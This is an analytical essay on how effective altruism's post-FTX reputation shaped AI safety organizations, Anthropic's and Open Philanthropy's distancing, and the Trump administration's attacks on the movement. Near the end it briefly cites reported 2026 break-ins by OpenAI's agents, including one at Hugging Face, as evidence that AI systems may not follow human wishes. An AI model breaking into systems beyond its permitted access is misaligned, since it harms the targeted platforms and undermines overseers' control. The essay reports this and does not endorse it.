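VentureBeat's report mentions FTX once, in the reporter's own parenthetical remark about how Bankman-Fried made effective altruism famous. It quotes nobody at NIST bringing him up. Christiano had a much closer connection to FTX than most effective altruists did, through the Alignment Research Center, which had taken an FTX grant and publicly promised to return it. The report mentions neither the center nor the grant. Perhaps the promise had settled the matter, or the objectors had never heard of the grant. An opponent who wanted to use FTX against Christiano could easily have found it.

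The association with effective altruism is harder to dismiss here than in the House letter, because government scientists reportedly objected to the movement by name. If VentureBeat's sources were accurate, some of them distrusted a qualified colleague partly because of his ties to effective altruism, which the FTX collapse had helped make notorious. But their work was measurement, which gave them a separate reason to be wary of a movement known for estimating the odds of unprecedented events. Their objections did not change the decision.

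### What became of the post and the institute

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after reaching agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Trump administration shifted the center's emphasis from safety to innovation.

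In April 2026 the administration pushed out the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, Curi and Caputo reported. By November the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

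Christiano stayed through most of this. When he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the center who had served under two administrations. He agreed to stay out of government work on OpenAI and out of all evaluations of AI models, which had been the core of his original job. The Financial Times still noted his past in effective altruism, but the coverage now raised the problem of a company recruiting an official responsible for AI safety.

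By then he was no longer head of AI safety. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of AI taking over within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. His critics in 2024 might have taken this as proof that they were right about him. Yet an administration hostile to AI "doomers" had kept him on as an adviser, even though it had removed Burns over ties to Anthropic, which Christiano had once helped to oversee.

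## How organizations distanced themselves from effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) has no membership to resign, so many organizations had no formal way to end their association with it after FTX failed. Christiano had the same difficulty, though he could end his conflict of interest with Anthropic by giving up his seat on the company's trust. Several organizations returned FTX money, but this settled a debt without ending their tie to the movement, so they tried other methods. Some leaders denied belonging to the movement, the movement's largest funder changed its name, and a charity broke itself up. Policy groups hired spokesmen with no history in EA, and a magazine with ties to an AI safety group published criticism of the movement.

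Almost nobody who took these steps cited FTX as the reason. Most of the steps would also have made sense without the fraud, so it is often unclear whether they were attempts at distancing.

### Daniel Colson and the AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 to find political solutions to catastrophic risks from AI. Within about two months it had met two dozen lawmakers, and news outlets including Axios and Vox were reporting its polls. In an October Semafor article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) wrote that Colson had recently tried to distance himself from effective altruism. She mentioned the uproar over Bankman-Fried's arrest in the same sentence but quoted no explanation from Colson, so the connection to FTX comes from her rather than from him.

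Matsakis also reported that a 2016 speaker biography listed Colson as co-director of a project to start student groups promoting effective altruism at every college. He may have changed his mind in the seven years since, but he had given officials little to check. The institute's first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance, so lawmakers could not find out whether EA donors were funding it. Colson had also once founded a cryptocurrency start-up, which is unlikely to have helped his credibility.

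Matsakis thought the new AI policy groups belonged to "the same broad ideological tradition" because they worried mainly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. By that standard, leaving the movement would not have put Colson outside the tradition unless he also stopped worrying about superintelligence, which was the institute's main subject.

### Anthropic and the "outdated term"

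Anthropic's leaders had a harder time making the case that their company was separate from effective altruism. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei, the company's president, about the movement in March 2025, she said she was no expert on it and did not identify with the terminology. "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term," she added. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

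The interview provoked a long discussion on an effective altruism forum, beginning with a post called *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. The writer did not object to the Amodeis declining the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company lacked strong ties to the movement, and listed many of those ties.

| Kind of tie | Examples from the forum post |
|---|---|
| Stated belief | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th |
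| Staff | Many early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for EA organizations |
| Governance | Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on the trust that helps oversee the company |
| Funding | Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jann Tallinn, three of the movement's largest funders, invested early |

Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, had reported a month earlier that Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was working on Anthropic's AI safety strategy. A commenter on the forum quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which described them as "both excited about effective altruism". Others thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone.

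Only Amodei can say whether she identifies with the term "effective altruism," but her claim that it was outdated is much weaker, since the head of an organization with the term in its name was helping to oversee her company at the time.

The forum writer guessed that Anthropic had made a communications decision because the label had bad associations in some circles. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist thought the quotations were misleading in isolation. He would not have said them himself, but he sympathized with anyone when a journalist searches their public statements for the most damning ones. He described the company as far closer to EA than almost any other large company, but far less close than an EA organization. He also said that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic came from people associated with EA.

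Daniela Amodei later gave a better answer, comparing herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some ways but has no political affiliation. This fits the record because she acknowledged the shared ideas and denied only membership.

Neither answer changed how outsiders described the company. In September 2026, while Trump administration officials were attacking Anthropic's leaders and the movement, Scribner (2026), in the Axios explainer *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that neither Amodei had identified as an effective altruist, and in the same sentence cited Time's finding of deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. In November, after Anthropic's stock market debut, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that some of its newly rich employees were effective altruists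 "hiding in plain sight". To a critic like Shultz, an employee who doesn't use the label may be hiding it, so no denial can count in the company's favor.

### When denial helps and when it backfires

Marketing researchers have studied a similar problem, how a company should react when a scandal hits a competitor. Arway's master's thesis, *Rival Brands’ Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (2019), sets out the usual theory. A scandal spreads to another brand if it brings that brand to mind and also seems to reveal something about it. When one hamburger chain sells contaminated beef, customers may well think of other chains and suspect that their beef is no better.

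*When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments in which a denial helped a competitor if the scandal had already made people suspicious of it. If people had not yet made the connection, the denial lowered their opinion of the competitor. One likely reason is that a denial repeats the accusation. Procter & Gamble spent years denying rumors that linked it to Satan worship, and even people who never believed them may think of Satan when they think of the company.

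The right advice for an AI safety group therefore depends on whether officials already connect it with the scandal, and commenters on the forum disagreed about this. One argued that very few people had heard of effective altruism, perhaps 20 percent even in the technology industry, and that evasive answers only validated the critics. Another replied that many people in AI did have a bad impression of the movement, especially because of Bankman-Fried. Neither had survey evidence. Both could be right about different audiences, but a group that gives an interview reaches all of those audiences at once.

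Denials can also offend people morally. In the doctoral dissertation *Brands in Crises*, Uzunogullari (2024) ran four experiments in which a brand denied responsibility for some harm. People rated the brand lower for denying it, even when one of its suppliers had done the harm, because they thought the denial was wrong in itself. Liberals reacted more strongly than conservatives when the crisis concerned values, such as the treatment of employees, but not when it concerned faulty products. A record of good deeds did not excuse a brand and, if anything, made people expect more of it. That should worry effective altruists, whose movement asks people to be unusually ethical.

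These results apply only in part, because the experiments tested a different kind of denial. The brands denied sharing a competitor's fault or causing a harm, whereas Colson and Amodei denied belonging to a movement, and hardly anyone had accused them of taking part in the fraud. The participants were also consumers judging brands. Unlike policymakers, they had no staff to look up a speaker biography from 2016 and no political reason to disbelieve what they read. And if Uzunogullari's political finding held in Washington, conservatives would be more forgiving of a denial about values, but the Trump administration has not been forgiving toward Anthropic.

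People can also overestimate the danger. Jared Fogle was the face of the sandwich chain Subway for years before he went to prison for sex crimes against children. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Cawley and Eddelbuettel looked for an effect on the chain's customers and consistently failed to find one. Customers seem to have separated Fogle from the sandwiches. An official could likewise separate Bankman-Fried from a proposal to test AI models, and some probably did so without prompting. The comparison is imperfect because officials can't judge a forecast about AI as directly as customers can judge a sandwich by eating it.

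### Open Philanthropy's new name

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its director of communications explained the decision in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). For most of its history, the organization had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and outsiders tended to treat the two as the same. It now wanted to advise many donors. A dozen partners had put more than $125 million into its lead poisoning fund, and its economic growth fund had raised over $120 million.

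The director also said that people often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations and that the word "open" no longer fit. When the founders chose the name in 2014, the staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote frankly about the possible downsides of new hires. They could not keep that up as the organization grew. The leadership discussed a new name in February 2025 and agreed to change it only if they found one they liked better. A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient", which is a number that multiplies the quantity beside it. The word also contains "co", for collaboration, and "efficient".

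The director did not mention effective altruism or FTX. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, likewise explained the change as a way for the organization to distinguish itself and its new initiatives from the original coalition of donors. It complained that the announcement did not acknowledge Open Philanthropy Advisors, a new nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024.

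Effective altruism's reputation may also have played a part in the name change, though this is an inference from the timing. Open Philanthropy's director began reviewing its public image in the summer of 2024, some months after Politico had made the organization notorious among people who follow AI policy, and a funder that wants new donors has reason to drop a name that might put them off. But the stated reasons are specific and fit what the organization was doing. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation over the previous two years, mostly for global health.

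If Open Philanthropy changed its name to distance itself from effective altruism (EA), the change did little to achieve that. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) announced the change openly. The organization still chooses causes that are important, neglected and tractable, the standard test among effective altruists. It planned to do more with Good Ventures, and one of its new funds continued to support work on the EA community.

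Open Philanthropy's silence about FTX was probably sensible. Uzunogullari cites earlier research in which silence or playing down a crisis worked when people could not easily blame the brand, and Open Philanthropy had never been part of FTX. It has less to gain from silence about its connection to effective altruism, which anyone can look up.

The change had mixed results for officials who wanted to know who was paying their advisers. Each fund now has a page listing the donors who agree to be named, which David Skaggs, the former congressman who criticized the lack of disclosure about Horizon's fellows, would presumably approve of. But each fund also has its own set of featured grants instead of sharing one central database, which may make it harder for a reporter or congressional aide to trace the money.

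The new name did not change how the press classified the funder. Ten months later, Scribner called Open Philanthropy "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving". He gave both names partly because he was discussing its 2017 donation to OpenAI. But he also wrote that EA-linked groups had been spending on AI safety for years, and linked to a page on Coefficient Giving's website as support. A few lines earlier, he had reminded readers that Bankman-Fried was once the movement's standard-bearer, so the funder again appeared close to Bankman-Fried, much as it had in Politico's first article on Horizon three years earlier.

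One article is limited evidence, and Scribner was a reporter explaining the movement rather than an official deciding whom to meet. His description was also accurate. A new name can keep some people from associating an organization with effective altruism at first, such as a donor who reads its brochure without having heard of it before. It does little to prevent that association among journalists and political opponents, who look up an organization's former name.

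### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures changed its structure, which is harder than changing a name. It gave up an arrangement that went back to the movement's beginnings. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a critical history, dates the movement's formal launch to February 2012, when Toby Ord, William MacAskill and two others started the Centre for Effective Altruism and brought Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours under its umbrella. All three later became projects of Effective Ventures.

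In December 2023, when Effective Ventures announced its settlement with the FTX estate, it also said that its projects would become independent organizations, each with its own leaders, operations staff and board. It described the change as a way to decentralize the movement and expected the process to take one to two years. One of the projects, 80,000 Hours, completed its separation in 2025.

Splitting the projects into separate organizations addressed a weakness. While they shared a legal home, FTX's donations to one project exposed all of them. A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours who had never dealt with Bankman-Fried worked for a charity under investigation by a regulator, and the same trustees had to manage the repayments, the inquiry and the ordinary business of every project. Separate boards limit how far one donor's disgrace can spread and let a regulator deal with one organization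 at a time, though they don't guarantee better oversight.

The break-up did little for the organizations' reputations, because it separated them from one another but left their connection to the movement intact. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept its name. Individuals also continued to link the legally separate organizations. Robinson had run the American charity before he took over the centre, and by March 2025 he was also on Anthropic's trust. An official who distrusts the network because its members sit on one another's boards would find it much the same after the break-up.

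### Choosing other messengers

Some groups were new and had no name to change, but they could choose who spoke for them. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who ran a telehealth company with his father, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2023, aiming to make it a major influence on AI policy. He told Matsakis that he was funding it entirely himself. She also found that he had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, and counted his organization among the think tanks with links to the movement.

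Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, became the organization's president and public face. He had left the House in 2005, four years before effective altruism began. In 2025 he joined Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, to set up super PACs that would support candidates from both parties who favored AI safeguards. Other groups approached conservatives directly. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, leads the Alliance for Secure AI, and Horizon ran a workshop with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation.

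Effective altruists had good reason to think they were the wrong people to persuade Republicans. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left. They are also mostly male, white and highly educated, with an average age of 32. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on an effective altruism forum, complains that people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the post, they want political alliances too large to build around a "niche ideology or moralizing language", and they think the movement's ideas have served their purpose by drawing attention to AI.

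Every industry in Washington hires former members of Congress, because they know how Congress works and current members take their calls, so hiring one does not prove this attitude. But Carson and Stewart had both won elections, so choosing them does address one complaint the movement faced in Oregon in 2022, where politicians resented well-funded outsiders who had never earned a local following.

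A new messenger does not settle questions about an organization's money or origins. A skeptical aide who liked Carson could still ask who founded his organization and who was funding it now. A new messenger works best when the answers are public, because an official who discovers them later may conclude that the messenger was there to hide them.

### Criticism from AI Frontiers

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the online magazine AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become entangled with the companies building AI and are too ready to accept a future run by AI systems. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

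The magazine's criticism of AI safety advocates comes from within the field. According to the AI Frontiers page *Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief and the founder and director of the Center for AI Safety, which funds it. The center had received grants from FTX and funding from Open Philanthropy. In September Hendrycks had published an article in the magazine arguing that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

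AI Frontiers publishes writers from many fields, and Williams's views are his own, but they fit the center's campaign at the time. In the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported that the center had led a public statement on the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development, issued the day before the company's stock market debut. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the statement.

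The criticism has substance whatever its motive. In the 2025 forum discussion, a commenter named Jason had already described a conflict of interest that arose because effective altruists hoped their allies at Anthropic would use their shares to support the movement's causes. A policymaker who knew this could reasonably discount any of the movement's proposals that would help Anthropic or hurt OpenAI, and the movement would have to prove that money had not influenced it. Another commenter guessed that EA sympathizers' shares were worth between $5 billion and $30 billion. The conflict has surely grown since then. Anthropic's market value closed its first day of trading at about $1.76 trillion before falling toward $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

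Jason suggested a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who decide on grants. A firewall would be a stronger form of distancing than an article, because an official could check whether it existed.

Nolan found other AI safety advocates breaking with Anthropic that autumn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Advocates who say this have a plausible answer to the charge that they want regulation to help Anthropic. That answer is less useful with officials who object to warnings of catastrophe themselves. In 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee complained that the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction lacked evidence, a criticism the center could not answer by denouncing effective altruism.

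### The case for openness

People who oppose distancing argue that it confirms the suspicion it is supposed to remove. The forum commenter who thought few people had heard of effective altruism made this case most strongly. He argued that downplaying whom you know for the sake of appearances looks worse than the connection itself, and that anyone who has left the movement should admit having belonged and, ideally, explain what changed. By this advice, Colson would have brought up his student organizing before Matsakis did, and Amodei could have given the answer the forum writer suggested, that many people at Anthropic "are motivated by EA principles".

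Distancing is also arguably unfair. Organizations draw staff, money and ideas from the movement, and if each one denies the connection to protect itself, only the people with the worst reputations will still use the label. A commenter who called himself "a proud EA" blamed the movement's decline on this cautious reaction to FTX as well as on the fraud itself.

Openness about ties to effective altruism also carries risks. An answer that satisfies a forum of effective altruists may become a hostile headline, and repeated hostile headlines can hurt a small group that depends on meetings with congressional staff. Some people who hire for EA organizations reported that candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they did not want the forum criticizing their personal lives. Nobody has compared how officials treated groups that admitted their ties with how they treated similar groups that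 denied them. The cases support only a narrower conclusion, that when a denial contradicts records that are easy to find, the contradiction becomes a news story of its own, as it did for Colson and Anthropic.

Some organizations have chosen to keep the label. The Centre for Effective Altruism has written about rebuilding the movement's brand. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay based on a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders, rejects the view that effective altruism is a "legacy movement" that should fade away as AI safety grows. It argues that effective altruists should instead take on neglected problems in the transition to advanced AI, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power.

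Organizations that keep the effective altruism label risk being associated with others who use it, because nobody controls its use. In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* reported that Manifund, which it called an EA fundraising body, had hired Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff "against considerable uproar". Ellison ran Alameda when it was spending FTX customers' deposits, and she pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. She had served her sentence and needed a job, but Jacobin put her photograph at the top of an article about the whole movement, four years after organizations in it had started trying to distance themselves from FTX.

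## The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism

Three years after FTX failed, senior officials in the Trump administration began to use effective altruism as an insult. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the movement's donors in November 2025. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric, and in September his department posted a slogan against the movement. By then Bankman-Fried was in prison and out of the news, and there is hardly any sign that officials brought him up to criticize AI safety advocates.

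### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks had long argued that the United States must keep regulation light to beat China. He cited polling in which people in China were far more optimistic about AI than Americans, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money", much of it from Open Philanthropy.

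Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Bankman-Fried. Roytburg's summary of Sacks's argument puts Bankman-Fried ahead of Moskovitz among the network's financiers. She quotes nothing from Sacks that names Bankman-Fried, so the emphasis may be hers, but the research Sacks relied on does include him.

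Bankman-Fried's money could have funded very little of the campaign that Sacks described. The FTX Future Fund's AI grants came to perhaps $30 million, about 3 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total, and the fund stopped paying three years before Sacks wrote. Weiss-Blatt herself called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better answer when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had bought the public's opinion, people would presumably share the donors' fears.

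Adelstein also correctly pointed out that a risk is no less real because some rich people believe in it. But Sacks had a fair point about concentrated funding. A few people pay for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, and an official who hears the same warning from five groups should know if they share a funder. Politico had raised the same concern about Horizon's fellows in 2023.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

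Anthropic was a trusted military supplier before Hegseth attacked it. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic had been public since 2022 and evidently did not prevent the clearance or the agreement.

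The dispute began that fall, when the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control. Dario Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons.

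At this stage officials were not talking about effective altruism. In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth promised that "Department of War AI will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*). In a memorandum that month, he rejected "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

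Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic and Amodei had "chosen duplicity". He accused them of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and called their principles "defective altruism". He then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, using a power that Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

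Neither post mentions FTX or Bankman-Fried, and Trump's does not mention effective altruism either. The two restrictions also had little to do with the movement. Civil liberties groups opposed mass surveillance long before effective altruism existed, and the movement's characteristic fear, that AI will escape human control, was not at issue in the contract.

Hegseth's underlying objection, which was more serious than his insults, was that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on that in combat. However, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, which would have let it avoid the restrictions.

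Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It defended the two exceptions, said that, to its knowledge, they had not affected a single government mission, and promised to sue. It did not respond to the remark about effective altruism, which fits its earlier efforts to avoid the label.

Effective altruists disagreed about the attack in *Department of War*, a discussion on one of their forums, but they were arguing about Trump and the ethics of weapons, not Bankman-Fried. One wrote that he had never been prouder to belong to the movement, and another that Hegseth's line had made his heart leap with joy. Others were uneasy. One warned that the movement had "a PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum" and was making it worse. Another noted that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because it thought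 the technology was not ready.

### What the courts made of it

Hegseth's language hurt the government in court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and she quoted the passage about effective altruism as evidence that Hegseth was punishing the company for its rhetoric and ideology. The government based its justification on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic could secretly alter or disable Claude, but the evidence showed that the company could not access the model once the department had installed it. Michael had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

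The government's lawyers argued that the department would have made the same decision even if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. They pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years, and that the government acted only after the company kept its restrictions. Lin was not persuaded, because nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On either account, the events that prompted the decision took place in early 2026, more than three years after FTX collapsed.

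A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Hegseth had made a second designation under a different statute, as Roger Parloff of the legal publication Lawfare explained, and Anthropic was challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company had lost, most likely in that second case.

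Criticism of the ban also came from the right. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) objected to flimsy security allegations and to officials who berate companies on social media.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The September slogan followed a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. A top Pentagon official publicly rejected one from an Anthropic researcher, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also warned of AI's dangers, and Amodei called on developers to pace their most advanced work. On September 14 Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

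The Pentagon's post appeared on X the same day, on the account of Michael, the department's chief technology officer. It read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT!" Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. He had negotiated with Amodei for three months and written the memorandum that called Anthropic hostile. His quarrel with the company was recent and personal enough to explain his interest in the movement, even if FTX had played no part.

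The post was part of a campaign. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The day the slogan appeared, The Free Press published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), an essay by Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense contractor Palantir. In passages that readers reposted on a conservative forum, Sankar called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. He objected that they give no priority to their own country or even their own species, and mentioned their concern for the welfare of shrimp.

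Shrimp also came up in an internal White House memo, which accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", according to Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Some effective altruists do want better treatment for farmed shrimp, because people raise them in enormous numbers and few charities try to help them. The accusation is unfair, because the movement has given much more attention to malaria, but it reflects a real disagreement. Effective altruists think that distance, nationality and perhaps species should matter little when people decide whom to help. An administration whose slogan is "America First" would probably dislike that idea even if every effective altruist had been honest.

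Officials said they rejected AI safety concerns because rules or a slowdown might let Chinese developers catch up. Forlini suggests they also feared that slower AI development would bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. She describes the culture-war language as a way to discredit public worry before it leads to legislation. These motives are a reporter's interpretation, but the timing is consistent with them. The Pentagon's post, which *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) calls "seemingly unprompted", makes more sense as a response to Amodei, Altman and the others who had just asked for a slower pace.

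Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine relief helped inspire the movement, replied in October. He wrote that the charity evaluator GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also argued that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not follow human wishes, and cited the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

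The break-ins support that warning, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of human extinction, which Trump called a hoax. Singer blamed the administration's attacks on the movement's work on AI. He did not mention FTX, even to argue that one criminal should not discredit the rest of the movement, apparently because he saw no accusation about Bankman-Fried that needed an answer.

### Who mentioned Bankman-Fried

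The officials' best-known remarks contain little trace of the fraud.

| Date | Speaker | Setting | Words | FTX or Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | David Sacks | X post | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | In the research he cited |
| February 27, 2026 | Donald Trump | Truth Social post | "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" | No mention |
| February 27, 2026 | Pete Hegseth | X post | "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" | No mention |
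| September 14, 2026 | The Pentagon | X post | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | No mention |
| September 2026 | Emil Michael | Fox News | "pretty dystopian" | None in the remarks reported |

Commentators were much less restrained. On September 18, four days after the slogan, Strom wrote on the conservative site HotAir that the leading figures in the FTX scandal and nearly all of the AI safety community came from the same movement. He called the groups that support Amodei's proposals a "clan" and said their independence was fake. His article reproduced a post by the Innovation Council claiming that Amodei was "copying literally the exact same tactics used by Sam Bankman-Fried" to win a regulatory monopoly. The group also said that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022.

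The claim about the funding is correct, but the claim about tactics is weaker. Bankman-Fried did lobby for crypto rules that suited FTX, and a company that asks for regulation of its own industry deserves suspicion. But plenty of honest companies also ask for regulation. To show that Amodei was seeking a monopoly, Strom would have needed to explain which of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Strom also overstated the connections, since many AI safety advocates have never belonged to the effective altruism movement or taken its money.

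People other than Trump's supporters also made the link. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to defend effective altruism and now considers it a cult, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) began its case against the movement by noting that it had "produced" Bankman-Fried. *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) told the left-wing readers of The Nation that the movement's excesses were far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complained of. In the conservative Washington Examiner, *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026) called it the atheist religion of the global tech elite, and the newspaper tagged the article with Bankman-Fried's name.

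Officials could therefore leave Bankman-Fried out and rely on others to bring him up. They may also have had reasons not to mention him. The Pentagon had bought from Anthropic despite his investment in the company, which would be awkward to explain if that investment were disqualifying. Sacks was promoting the crypto industry as well as AI, so he had little to gain from reminding people of crypto's most famous fraud. No official is known to have given either reason.

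### Whether the hostility depended on FTX

The best argument that FTX mattered is that Hegseth could use "effective altruism" as an insult, in a post for millions of readers, without explaining it. Before November 2022, few Americans outside universities and the technology industry had heard of the term, and those who had would not have taken it as an accusation. Hegseth used it alongside "duplicity", "cloaked" and "sanctimonious", words for people who hide what they want behind a show of virtue, as Bankman-Fried had done. Readers could make that connection even if Hegseth was not thinking of Bankman-Fried. Without the scandal, the term would probably have puzzled them.

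Policy and partisanship are a stronger explanation for the hostility, because they account for the timing and targets of the attacks. Hegseth complained about "woke" AI in January and about effective altruism in February, though the contract dispute had not changed. Trump still preferred "woke" on the afternoon Hegseth switched. Both men seem to have wanted a label for a company that had defied them, and to have cared little which one they used.

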